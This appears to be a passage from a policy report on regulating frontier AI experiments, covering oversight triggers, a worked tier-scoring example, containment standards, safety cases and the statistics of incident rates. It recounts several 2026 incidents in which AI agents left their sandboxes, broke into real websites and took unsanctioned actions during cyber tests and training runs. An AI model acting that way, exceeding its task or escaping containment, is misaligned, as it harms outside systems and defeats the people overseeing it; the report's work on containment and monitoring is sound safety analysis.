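A badly designed law could reduce safety research. If a lab needs permission to test whether a model can attack a network, but not to train or sell the model, it will run fewer tests. A similar problem occurred in biology, where the funding pause of 2014 initially stopped work that researchers needed to test treatments for MERS. Lawmakers can limit this effect by requiring certain tests and by applying the same containment rules to commercial training runs in which models use tools. Amodei's June proposal includes compulsory testing by a qualified third party. But requiring tests protects only those that the law names. Many useful discoveries start when a researcher studies an odd behaviour that no statute mentions, and that work would still face an extra burden.

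Delay worries even people who work in government. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, worries about how fast the technology is moving compared with the institutions that must respond, according to The Indian Express. A legal deadline can limit delay, but it can also mean that models are released before their evaluation is finished. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed framework in which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's testing body, must evaluate models before release. If the centre doesn't finish in time, the developer may release the model anyway. The requirement's strength therefore depends on the centre's capacity, and the centre was due to receive about $10 million in 2026. Capacity would also be a problem if officials had to approve each experiment, but much less so if the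 operator had to check its own network before starting and keep the records for an inspector.

Small groups and academics could struggle with rules that a large company can afford. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's legislative proposal, would exempt them by covering only models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, and only if their developer earns over $500 million from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research and development. These thresholds make sense for a law on releasing models. Irregular, which ran the environments behind several incidents, is a contractor, and Trajectory Labs, whose agents bombarded Epoch's website, is a small company using Google's model. The thresholds would be a mistake in a law on experiments because they could exempt companies like these. A better exemption would depend on what the experiment could damage. The rules would then cover an academic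 who connects a powerful agent to the internet, but not one who gives a model a written exam.

Oversight also gives more people access to dangerous information. A test report might reveal software flaws that nobody has fixed, or explain how to get a model's help with a weapon. AISI keeps much of its research private, and the H5N1 dispute showed how hard it is to share sensitive results with only some people. But a containment reviewer needs much less information than a scientist trying to reproduce a result. The reviewer can examine the network, the monitoring and the incident log without reading the model's answers about pathogens. Trade secrets are harder to keep from the reviewer, because the logs may reveal how a company trains its models. Amodei's September essay cites banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the companies they oversee. A statute could penalize leaks, though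 it could not rule them out.

Another worry is that the largest labs will write the rules to suit themselves. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Amodei's June proposals would bring accusations of trying to lock in Anthropic's dominance. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow down and was about to go public. Karpf also calls the status quo, in which a few unencumbered companies race for customers and investment, "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes". He objects to who sets the limits, and that objection applies even more strongly to self-regulation. Lawmakers should still look closely at who would bear a proposal's costs. Long, vague paperwork favours companies with large legal departments, whereas Anthropic's size thresholds would spare new competitors.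 Anthropic has not supported every law, either, and in 2024 it wrote to California's lawmakers with objections to a frontier AI bill, as Noema mentions.

Trump objects that rules at home would help rivals abroad, mainly China. Amodei shares part of this concern. He opposes a halt to AI development because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he says that American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Altman's answer to the concern is that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* argues that any practical plan to slow AI progress must include a policy on China. That is probably right about a general slowdown, but oversight of experiments is a much smaller intervention. Adding a few days to each major round of tests would use up very little of a six-month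 lead, though waiting months for approval would use up most of it.

The last objection is that nobody agrees how to measure safety. The Institute for Security and Technology compares the phrase "critical safety incident" with a 2022 US law on reporting cyberattacks, which four years later still had no settled definition of the incidents companies must report. OpenAI has suggested basing capability thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. OpenAI calls it the company's closest approximation of a model's IQ. Perplexity might help identify models that need more care, but it can't show whether a particular experiment is safe.

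Much of the oversight at issue concerns facts an inspector can check, such as whether a test environment had an internet connection, whether anyone watched the run, and how long the operator took to respond to an alert. Rules that require a judgment about overall risk are easier to satisfy with paperwork alone. Mowshowitz claims that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's transparency law while continuing to follow its own policy. He supports compulsory risk reports but doubts that anyone could write a requirement that a determined company couldn't game.

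### How far the comparison with biology holds

Biology shows that a country can make oversight of dangerous experiments compulsory, but AI experiments differ from biological ones in ways that should change the rules.

Unlike a pathogen, a capable agent may plan ways around whatever stands between it and its goal, and many agents may do so together. A safety cabinet that contains a virus today will contain it tomorrow unless someone damages or misuses the cabinet, but an environment that held last year's model may not hold this year's. This is a reason to contain agents more strictly than pathogens, with fresh checks for each new model and monitoring throughout the run. Software has some advantages, because the operator can stop, record and repeat a run, none of which is possible with an infected person. But records help only if someone can interpret them, and Chan called the AI tools that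 investigators used to review the Hugging Face agents' records "super, super unreliable".

Anthropic's review of its past cybersecurity tests alone covered 141,006 runs, while the Select Agent Program received two requests in 2024 for its special prior approval. Spending an hour on each run would have taken about 78 outside reviewers a year. This difference in volume is a reason to use different rules for AI experiments. Many runs repeat the same task in the same environment, so a reviewer could examine the environment once, approve a range of uses and then inspect a sample of the records. The volume doesn't justify looser rules, because a single fault in a shared environment can affect thousands of runs.

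The hazard of an AI experiment depends on the tools and settings as well as the model. OpenAI's models, for example, could be far less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software of ordinary ChatGPT. Biosafety levels similarly take account of the procedure as well as the organism, but an AI lab can change the hazard much faster than a biology lab can. Someone can open a network connection or switch off a classifier in moments, and the model will look the same to an inspector. The rules therefore need a trigger other than a list of dangerous models, and a significant change of settings should require a new check. The same reasoning supports looser containment rules for experiments without tools or network access than the model alone would suggest.

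Much of the oversight of American biology has relied on conditions attached to research funding, which would have almost no effect on the leading AI companies. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it sold shares in November, and no research grant could give the government comparable influence over it. Oversight of these companies would need a different legal basis, such as a statute like Canada's law on human pathogens, which also covers private laboratories. American officials can't rely on the milder pressure they apply to universities, which strengthens the case for compulsory oversight but doesn't settle how demanding the rules should be.

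Finally, the risky experiment is often ordinary product development. A university can usually separate a disputed virus study from the rest of its work, but an AI company that trains an agent with tools may be running a hazardous experiment and building next year's product at the same time. This overlap is a reason to make the approval rule looser than the one for the most sensitive biological work, because requiring prior approval for every such run would amount to requiring a licence to do business. It is also a reason to allow fewer exemptions. The American review of dangerous pathogen studies between 2017 and 2024 left out vaccine production, but a similar exemption for commercial AI training would leave out some of the runs in which OpenAI first saw signs of trouble. Altman and Amodei both now accept that safety work has to start before a model is finished. Altman says the industry's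 older safety frameworks concentrated on releasing finished models, and Amodei wants companies to assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using one internally.

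## Deciding which experiments need which level of oversight

A law on AI experiments has to define which ones it covers. The trigger could be the size of the developer, the computing power used to train the model, the model's measured capabilities, or features of the experiment itself, such as whether an agent can reach the internet. A trigger that would have missed several of the 2026 incidents is probably a poor choice.

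### Four possible triggers

Developer size is the easiest trigger to check, because revenue and research spending appear in a company's accounts. It suits duties that only a large company can afford, such as hosting permanent inspectors. But a size threshold, like those in Anthropic's legislative proposal, could miss Irregular and Trajectory Labs, and it would miss AISI, which has no AI sales. A law could instead make large developers responsible for every test of their models, wherever it happens. That would have covered Anthropic's runs in Irregular's environments. But it would be much harder to justify holding Google responsible for a test that Trajectory Labs designed and ran through Google's ordinary developer interface.

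Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, is a property of the model, so a rule based on it could apply to anyone who runs that model. The developer knows the figure before testing begins, but outside testers often don't, because leading labs rarely publish it. The bigger problem is that training compute doesn't depend on the experiment, so a written exam and a three-day attack on a live network would fall under the same rule if they used the same model. Testers can also make a model far more capable without further training, as researchers did with GPT-4 Turbo by improving its supporting software.

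Legal definitions of this kind can also steer attention toward released products. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is based on the definitions in Californian and EU law, mainly covers models that OpenAI has released. It covers internal models only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight.

Measured capability is the criterion closest to what people fear, and AI companies tend to favour it. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve company policies it compared in December 2025, and the EU's code of practice calls for companies to define measurable risk tiers based on capabilities. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) commits OpenAI to working with Congress on mandatory, capability-based regulation.

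But companies have mostly set their thresholds with catastrophes in mind. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The agents that bombarded Epoch's website needed far less ability than it would take to cause such harm. A capability trigger also leaves it to the developer, which usually knows the most about the model, to determine whether the law applies.

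The operator of an experiment knows before it starts whether the agents have tools, which safeguards are off and how many copies will run. Requiring oversight based on these features would treat a lab, a contractor and a government institute equally. However, a rule that covered only agents with "live internet access" would have applied to AISI's July test and the Epoch case but missed the OpenAI and Irregular cases, because the people running those tests believed there was no connection. To include them, the law would have to cover any agent that could reach a network if containment failed, which is nearly every agent that can run code.

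Without a minimum level of capability, that wording would also cover a student trying out a weak coding agent on a laptop. OpenAI combined the two approaches in its rules after the Hugging Face attack. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company now requires its new monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. A statute could apply similar wording to any organisation. This seems the best available trigger, but it requires someone to judge a model's capability before the test meant to measure it.

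### The circular problem

Reviewers need to know how capable a model is before deciding how carefully to test it, but they find that out by testing it. The simplest starting assumption is that a new model is at least as capable as its predecessor. If the predecessor could break into well-defended networks, the operator prepares for the new model to be able to do the same.

The early runs should also be restricted, because the new model may be much better than the one before. The operator might begin with a few copies, a short time limit and no network connection, then relax one restriction at a time. These runs still need containment that matches the assumed level, since a sandbox can leak, as OpenAI's did in July.

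The operator then raises the tier if the results justify it or leave too much doubt. OpenAI did this with Astra. On 7 August 2026, it concluded that it could not rule out that Astra's cyberattack capabilities had reached Critical, the higher of its two capability levels. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, although it had not yet classified the model. After further evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September that the model did meet the Critical threshold. OpenAI had therefore begun applying its strictest controls 25 days before it confirmed that Astra needed them.

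An experiment's oversight tier should be easier to raise than to lower, because a model's weak result may only reflect a poor test. Under OpenAI's framework, testers should use a version of the model that almost never refuses, the most capable settings and the best supporting software available. Some testing falls short of this. Anthropic's public record of changes to its policy (Anthropic, 2026) includes a 2024 admission that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. An operator who wants a lower tier should have to show that the test gave the model at least as much help as it will have in the planned experiment.

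Anthropic first tried to get around the circularity with a safety buffer, so that tests would give warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in scale away from a dangerous capability. The company dropped the fixed figure in October 2024 because the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be.

The second approach has lasted longer. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that this was becoming harder to rule out and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. It had already promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. This avoids much of the circularity, because staff can compare a new model with an old one more easily than they can prove that the new one falls short of a dangerous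 level. The company still decides what counts as "clearly" more capable, so a regulator would want to see the comparison.

### The tiers that labs already use

Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels on the biosafety levels of biology laboratories. As GovAI explains, the original policy matched each level of capability to the protections it required. At first the levels described both models and safeguards, but from October 2024 they described only safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still defined them this way, as sets of technical and operational measures.

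The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July 2026 uses safety levels only to describe protections that Anthropic already has, so it doesn't give regulators a finished AI version of biosafety levels to copy. The policy explains that fixed lists of controls for future models proved "overly rigid". For dangerous capabilities, it now recommends that developers make a strong argument that they have contained the risk. This approach is more adaptable, but an inspector can check a list of controls much more easily than an argument.

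OpenAI classifies a capability as High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and as Critical if it creates an unprecedented kind of threat. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's critical capability levels, at which a model without precautions could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. In April 2026, the company added a lower set, called tracked capability levels, to spot less extreme risks sooner.

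| Policy | Before release | During testing and internal use |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Risk reports every three to six months cover all released models | The reports cover some internal models, including any that do large-scale, fully autonomous research |
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | A High model needs safeguards against severe harm | A High model needs security controls during development, and a Critical model needs full safeguards |
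| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) | A model at a critical level needs a safety case review | Large-scale internal use needs the same review, but only for advanced AI research capabilities |

These policies classify models, and most of their precautions guard against misuse by users and theft of the model, so an experiment could comply with all of them and still run in a poorly isolated environment. Anthropic's current policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for sabotage by AI systems and one for automated research. It has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, although Claude's break-ins at three organisations all happened during cybersecurity tests.

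OpenAI's Critical level comes closest to governing experiments, because it applies throughout development. Under the framework, OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. Before using a model with High cyber capabilities internally at large scale, it must have safeguards in case the model is misaligned, but a test with a dozen copies might not count as large-scale. The framework also covers agents that OpenAI uses only internally, if they substantially advance what AI can do.

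OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise the framework to bring its safeguards for training and deployment together, and by November it had adopted a system closer to what a regulator would need. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. During research, the company can't yet rely on the model to behave well, so it depends more on isolation and monitoring, and it thinks frontier training should have no live internet access. The conditions therefore vary with the setting as well as the model. But OpenAI's own advisory group and a committee of its foundation's board oversee the decisions, so nobody outside the organisation has to agree to them.

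### A worked example

Suppose a lab plans three experiments on a new model whose predecessor reached the High level. In the first, the lab removes the model's refusals and asks it exam questions about dangerous pathogens for 40 minutes. In the second, 200 copies of the model repair software for eight hours in an offline sandbox, with the normal safeguards on. In the third, 20 copies with all safeguards off and live internet access attack a practice network for three days.

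The law could require prior approval for some experiments, notification for others and only self-certification for the rest. Under self-certification, the operator checks the experiment against published conditions, signs a statement that the experiment meets them and keeps the records.

The scale below is invented for illustration. An experiment's score is the sum of its scores on the first four factors, multiplied by its score for reach, meaning what the model could affect outside the experiment. A score of up to 5 means self-certification, 6 to 14 means notification, and 15 or more means prior approval. The highest possible score is 24.

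| Factor | Scale | Knowledge quiz | Coding agent | Cyber agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 0 below High, 1 High, 2 Critical or not ruled out | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Safeguards off | 0 none, 1 some, 2 all | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Duration | 0 under an hour, 1 up to a day, 2 longer | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Copies | 0 up to 10, 1 up to 100, 2 more | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Sum | | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Reach | 1 text only, 2 tools in a tested sandbox, 3 live internet or an untested sandbox | 1 | 2 | 3 |
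| Score | Sum × reach | 3 | 8 | 18 |
| Tier | | Self-certification | Notification | Prior approval |

For the quiz, the operator would record the model version, who could read the answers and how they were stored. Leaked answers could do harm, but the model cannot act on anything. For the coding agent, the operator would tell the regulator about the sandbox, the number of copies and the date of the last isolation test, and could start at once. For the cyber agent, the operator would have to wait until a reviewer had agreed to the targets, the limits on where agents may go and how to stop them.

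All three cases use the same model, so a trigger based only on training compute or capability would have required the same oversight for each. Multiplying by reach keeps the quiz's score well below the coding agent's. Adding reach instead would give the quiz a 4 and the coding agent a 6, even though the quiz can't affect anything outside the experiment.

The scale can be applied to a real incident, OpenAI's July test, which had some safeguards off, lasted more than a day and involved about 1,200 agents. If the models were at the High level, the first four factors add up to 6. Staff had seen signs of unwanted internet access in May and June, so the sandbox should have counted as untested. That brings the score to 18, which requires prior approval. If OpenAI had been allowed to count the sandbox as tested, the score would have been 12 and the experiment would have needed only notification.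 An operator should therefore lose the lower reach score after any sign of a leak, until someone has tested the isolation again.

The scoring works less well for the Epoch case. About 40 agents ran for a few hours with the normal protections on and open internet access. If their model was at the High level, the score is 9, so Trajectory Labs would only have had to notify the regulator and could have started immediately. A regulator who found this too lenient could require prior approval for every covered agent experiment with live internet access, whatever its score. That would be simpler to enforce, but it would delay many harmless tests in which agents only need to look something up.

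The cut-off points are arbitrary, and another drafter might weigh duration more heavily or count copies differently. The exercise still helps because the operator must write down five facts before starting. The operator's logs and settings can confirm four of them. Only the fifth, capability, requires much judgment, and the assumption about the predecessor gives a starting point for judging it.

### How tiers fail

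A lab can split an experiment to stay below an oversight threshold. Suppose the lab runs its cyber agents in two batches of ten and restarts each batch every day. The number of copies now scores 0 and duration scores 1, so the total falls from 18 to 12 and the lab no longer needs approval, even though the agents do the same work for the same number of hours. To prevent this, the rules could count all runs with the same model, environment and purpose within 30 days as one experiment, including runs by contractors. An inspector would compare the declarations with records from the computers that ran the jobs, looking for identical tasks under different names and for many runs that end just below a limit.

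A series of small changes to a model can have the same effect as splitting. OpenAI's framework ordinarily requires no extra safety measures when staff adapt a model that did not reach the High level, unless they have reason to believe its capabilities have grown significantly. That is sensible for one minor update, but ten could add up to a large change. The inspector should therefore compare the current model with the last version that went through full testing.

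If the law covers only evaluations, a lab could also avoid oversight by relabelling a test as training or ordinary internal use. A reinforcement learning run can use the same hacking tasks and scoring as an evaluation, and it can be just as dangerous. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes an incident in September in which a model reached the live internet during a training run. OpenAI's monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and the company now monitors all its frontier reinforcement learning runs as well as its evaluations.

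A definition based on tool use removes most of the advantage of relabelling a run, because the run's purpose no longer matters. An inspector could sample jobs from the lab's computers, ignore their titles and check whether the model used tools. The inspector should also check whether the run changed the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. If it did, the lab has a new model and can no longer rely on the old capability rating.

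Finally, lists and thresholds go out of date, as they did in biology. Anthropic changed its definition of the threshold for automated research in April 2026 and again in July, and conceded that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". In 2024 the company stopped specifying its tests in advance because the most accurate ones changed too often. Some thresholds turn out to be too strict. Anthropic once planned to raise its protections when a model could copy itself and survive on its own, but later decided that the level of ability it had chosen did not justify them.

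Others are vague from the start. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises the High threshold for cyberattacks because it depends on "automating" the work, when a model could help human attackers a great deal before it automates anything. The commentary also calls the Critical threshold extremely high, yet Astra met that threshold less than 17 months after OpenAI published it.

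A legal trigger set at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol would also become outdated. If cheap models match Sol, the rule could cover thousands of small software firms. The legislature could leave the reference model and the scoring scale to regulations that expire after a year, so that officials have to update or renew them. An inspector would check whether each capability rating is older than the model version in use, and whether the operator has since given the model better tools or more computing power. AISI's decision to allow open internet access would have failed this check because it rested on a judgment about earlier models.

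## Setting and checking containment standards

Under a tiered law, most agent experiments would start without anyone's approval, so protection would depend mainly on the containment rules. The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments*, published on 12 November 2026, is a useful starting point for those rules. It covers cyber tests in which agents can run code or have tools, credentials or network access, and tests with safeguards reduced or switched off. It is only guidance, but a legislature could make much of it legally binding.

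### What an operator would have to do

In the previous section's cyber test, 20 agents with all safeguards off attack a practice network for three days with live internet access. The operator would first justify that access in writing, naming the sites the agents need, explaining what the test would lose without them and setting a time for the access to end. If the agents only need to download tools, the operator can often copy the tools into the environment beforehand and close the connection. After its July incident, AISI decided that staff must justify internet access, which had been the default in its cyber tests. OpenAI is reviewing how it assesses requests for internet access in outside tests, according to Paubox's *AI Safety Institute discloses cases of models acting without authorization*. A justification should also expire when a more capable model arrives, so that operators don't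 repeat AISI's lapse.

Next, the operator would separate the test environment from real systems. The Australian guidance recommends threat modelling (working out in advance how agents could misuse their tools, permissions or network access). It also recommends limited permissions and short-lived credentials that staff can quickly revoke. A legal standard could also require operators to test the isolation before each series of runs and after any change to the environment. Operators also need to check that invented targets don't share names with real systems. In one of Irregular's tests, an OpenAI model broke into a real website that had the same name as its fictional target, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*.

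Telling a model to stay inside the environment is worth doing, but it doesn't count as separation. The Australian guidance cautions against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards, and AISI similarly concluded that good containment should not depend on the model respecting its limits. AISI is also adding checks that each task can be solved by the intended route, because a faulty prompt in some of its July runs had led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. Better prompts alone would not have been enough, since agents also went out of bounds in some runs where they had everything they needed.

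A containment standard should require live monitoring that alerts a person during the run, because reviewing logs days later is not enough. AISI's general security monitoring caught the July activity after the fact, and the institute accepts that monitoring built for the evaluation could have flagged or blocked it sooner.

The person who receives the alert needs the authority to stop the run without asking a manager or a client. The standard should require the operator to name that person and to cover nights and weekends. AISI's agents began their unsanctioned activity on a Saturday, and the alert came on Tuesday morning. The Australian guidance recommends testing emergency shutdown procedures in advance. Written stop conditions would also leave less to the judgment of on-call staff. In June, on-call staff at OpenAI saw no need to stop a suspicious run.

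The operator must also protect the model's weights. Most containment keeps an agent from reaching outside systems, but people may also try to steal a model whose safeguards are off. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes the risk that a malicious employee could give a model's weights to a foreign government, or that outside attackers could get access to an unrestricted version. The standard could limit who may use or copy the model, and require a log of its use and copying. A contractor would usually need only remote access to a model on the developer's servers, so the developer could refuse to hand over a copy.

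A response plan should specify who isolates the machines, who preserves the logs and who looks for other affected runs. AISI's response in July is a reasonable example to follow. Within an hour of the alert, its staff had ended all the evaluation runs and isolated the relevant machines. They also cut off internal access to the most capable models, then searched all the runs for similar behaviour using automated scans and expert review.

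Finally, the operator would notify anyone affected and clean up. AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left on the platform and to notify the users the agents had dealt with. Cleanup is important because leftovers can cause further trouble. Later agents found and used accounts and files that one AISI agent had left behind.

### What AISI changed, and what others have published

After the incident, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and committed to three changes before resuming them: tighter controls on internet access, real-time monitoring, and a reassessment of how it designs evaluations and their environments. On 1 October 2026, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made all three and could resume most of its evaluation work. Its new design principle is to assume that a capable model may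 try to act beyond its task, and to limit in advance how far it could get.

AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations before it added them to the cyber ranges, where agents practised attacking computers. Until then, the cyber ranges had looser network rules because they were meant to copy an attacker's conditions, but a legal standard should require a fresh justification for each exception of this kind.

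AISI describes the changes as the first phase of continuing work. In August, it had also promised to audit past evaluations for similar behaviour that nobody had noticed, and was discussing the scope of an independent review with METR. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security, supported the security work. But AISI itself chose the conditions for resuming and announced that it had met them. If a private lab did the same, people would ask who had checked that the conditions were met.

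AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published on 12 October, sets out the technical practices that the institute considers most urgent for frontier developers, partly because risks now emerge while companies are still developing a model. AISI proposes to work with developers and others on best practice that could later inform formal technical standards, but it is "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". This may reflect its position as much as its view of regulation. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that the institute depends on the labs' goodwill for access to their models. Demanding rules that the labs opposed would therefore be awkward. Parliament doesn't depend on the labs in this way, and could make the practices compulsory once AISI and the industry had worked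 out the details.

Other public bodies have published more about measuring models than about containing them. In July, an international network of government institutes, including the British and American ones, completed its first guidance for outside evaluators. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the guidance, which covers choosing benchmarks, drawing out a model's abilities, making results comparable and keeping logs. The guidance builds on a publication by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, and the network plans to turn to agents next. The Frontier Model Forum's report on capability assessments is also about how to establish what a model can do. When the US government announced new voluntary evaluations by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Cybersecurity Dive reported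 that it was unclear what testing standards the centre would use.

Good measurement guidance can help containment indirectly, because the logs that make a result reproducible also help investigators after an incident. But an operator could follow all the benchmarking advice and still leave a network connection open.

### Safety cases

The steps above produce a lot of separate evidence, and someone has to decide whether, taken together, it shows that the system is safe. A safety case sets out that argument in a single document. AISI's 2024 definition ties the argument to one setting for training or use, so a case written for one environment may not hold in another. OpenAI already writes a safety case before its most ambitious reinforcement learning runs.

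In an invented example, the main claim for a training run with tools might be that no agent will affect an outside system, and that if one starts to, staff will stop it within 15 minutes. This claim depends on several smaller ones, each with its own evidence. A test that week could show that the environment's connections are closed. Records of simulated incidents could show that the monitor detects trouble, and a timed drill could show that the person on duty can stop every agent. Someone then has to accept the argument before the run begins. At OpenAI, nobody outside the organisation has to agree, so the company in effect accepts its own argument.

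A safety case can look complete but rest on a bad assumption. The connection test might have missed a route, or the new model might behave unlike anything in the simulated incidents. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that regulation should require developers to list and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations. Outside experts would review the justifications, and development would stop if the justifications were inadequate. For existing models, Barnett and Thiergart identify three main assumptions: that evaluators have considered every way the model could cause harm, that a model that fails the test tasks would also fail the dangerous ones, and that the testers have drawn out the model's full abilities.

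They think these assumptions may be defensible when the danger is human misuse, but see no clear way to justify them when the model itself might act harmfully, because it could find routes that no human considered. Applying this standard strictly to every agent experiment would stop a lot of useful research. But their criticism mainly applies to arguments that a model is incapable of serious harm. In November 2024, AISI published a template for such "inability" arguments, covering offensive cyber capabilities. Few people would now accept such an argument for a model like Mythos 5. A safety case for testing that model has to assume that it can attack real systems, and show that the containment would still hold.

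Barnett and Thiergart also believe that evaluations should probably go ahead even where nobody can justify the assumptions, as long as developers don't use the results to claim that a model is safe. This distinction is sensible because a weak case for releasing a model is a reason to delay the release, and may be a reason to test more.

### What a clean record can prove

A regulator might prefer to look at results instead of the argument. It could set a maximum rate, such as 1 incident in 100,000 runs, and ask operators to show that they were below it. Anthropic's review found three incidents in 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 47,000. In AISI's July test, 10 of 122 runs went wrong, or about 8%.

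Proving this would take a very large number of runs. If the chance of an incident is *p* in each run, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After *n* clean runs, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. To show a rate below 1 in 100,000, an operator therefore needs about 300,000 clean runs, more than twice as many as Anthropic reviewed. A single incident would raise the number to about 474,000. By then the operator would probably be testing a different model, and the old runs would be poor evidence about it.

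AISI's smaller test shows that a short clean record proves little. Mythos 5 had nine bad runs out of 43, GPT-5.6 Sol had one out of 35, and the other five models had none in a combined 44. By the rule of three, 44 clean runs are still compatible with an incident rate of almost 7%.

Even these calculations are too generous, because they assume that runs are independent, while runs that share an environment share its faults. According to SC Media, Irregular later said that its customers' disclosures all traced back to the same issue in one evaluation scenario. At AISI, most of the unsanctioned actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, and some later agents used what an earlier one had left behind.

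The table shows how much correlation between runs in the same environment matters for 300,000 clean runs. At a correlation of 0, one run's result has no bearing on another's, and at 1, all runs in the same environment have the same result. With *m* runs in each environment and a correlation of *r*, a standard approximation estimates the effective number of independent runs by dividing the total number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*.

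| How the operator made the 300,000 runs | Correlation within an environment | Equivalent number of independent runs | Rate the operator can claim to be below |
|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 0 | 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000 runs in each of 300 environments | 0.1 | About 3,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 1,000 runs in each of 300 environments | 1 | 300 | 1 in 100 |
| All in one environment | 1 | 1 | None worth claiming |

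Nobody knows the real correlation, and it probably differs between kinds of fault. An open connection affects every run in an environment, while an agent's decision to misuse it may vary from run to run. But a regulator who saw only the figure of 300,000 could overestimate the evidence a thousandfold.

Inspecting the set-up is much more efficient. An inspector who tests every connection in an environment checks that risk for all 1,000 runs at once, and the result holds until someone changes the settings. If inspections reliably find faults, 300 clean ones would support the same claim as the 300,000 runs in the third row. The inspector should do the testing or watch it, since an operator's assurance can be wrong. *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that after the problem with Irregular's environments came to light, OpenAI said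 publicly that Irregular had told it the issues were no longer active. OpenAI may also have checked this itself, but a standard should require the client or an inspector to do so.

Records make inspection useful even after a test has ended. SC Media's commentary describes a hypothetical evaluator that discovers, three months after a test, that the environment was misconfigured. To tell the customer which runs were affected, the evaluator needs a record of the version that ran, its configuration, who approved it and what changed. Keeping these records takes little effort, and it would let an evaluator warn the affected customers within hours of finding a fault.

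### How much realism a test needs

The strictest containment would keep every agent offline, but the results might then understate what a model could do for an attacker with an ordinary internet connection. AISI allowed internet access for this reason, and it still wants its new controls to keep its cyber tests realistic.

An open internet connection makes a test more like a real attack, but the test may still be artificial in many other ways. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is "very difficult to make sure that these results actually tell us much" outside the tested setting. Barnett and Thiergart write in their other 2024 paper that evaluators can make statistical predictions about tasks drawn from the same set, but don't know how well a capability shown in one context carries over to another.

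An operator can also increase realism in stages. Diario TI's *Proponen evaluar agentes de IA* describes a proposal to begin with simulated networks and invented targets, then move to monitored environments with authorised destinations and decoy data. Agents would get access to outside systems only in exceptional cases, with a list of permitted destinations. Experiments on a consenting organisation's systems can provide some of the realism that simulations lack, as when Epoch knowingly took part in further experiments on its site.

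The operator should have to show that each stage of wider access reveals capabilities the previous stage missed. Suppose agents solve 60% of the challenges offline with a well-stocked library of tools, and 62% with access to a few approved sites. Opening the whole internet would be hard to justify. If the figures were 30% and 60%, the offline test would badly understate what the agents can do, and the operator would have a much better case for some access.

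The value of a more realistic test also depends on how the developer will use the score, because underestimating a capability does the most harm when the developer uses the low score to justify weaker safeguards. A developer who treats the offline result as a minimum, and prepares safeguards for a considerably more capable model, can often skip the riskier test. A developer who wants to use a low score to justify light safeguards should have to test the model more realistically before releasing it. This approach would remove the need for open internet access when testing many models, though probably not the most capable ones, whose upper limits people most want to know.

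### Rules about methods and rules about results

A prescriptive standard tells operators what to do, while a performance standard sets the result and lets them choose how to achieve it. *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends that guidelines for evaluating AI focus on desired outcomes rather than specific technical methods. Methods age quickly in this field, and Anthropic abandoned its fixed lists of controls for future models because they were too rigid.

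For containment, however, the most important outcome is that nobody outside gets hurt, and the arithmetic above shows that an operator can't prove this with a run of clean results. A regulator who relied on that outcome alone would mostly learn of violations after the harm. Each element of containment therefore needs a rule that someone can check beforehand.

| Element | Prescriptive version | Performance version |
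|---|---|---|
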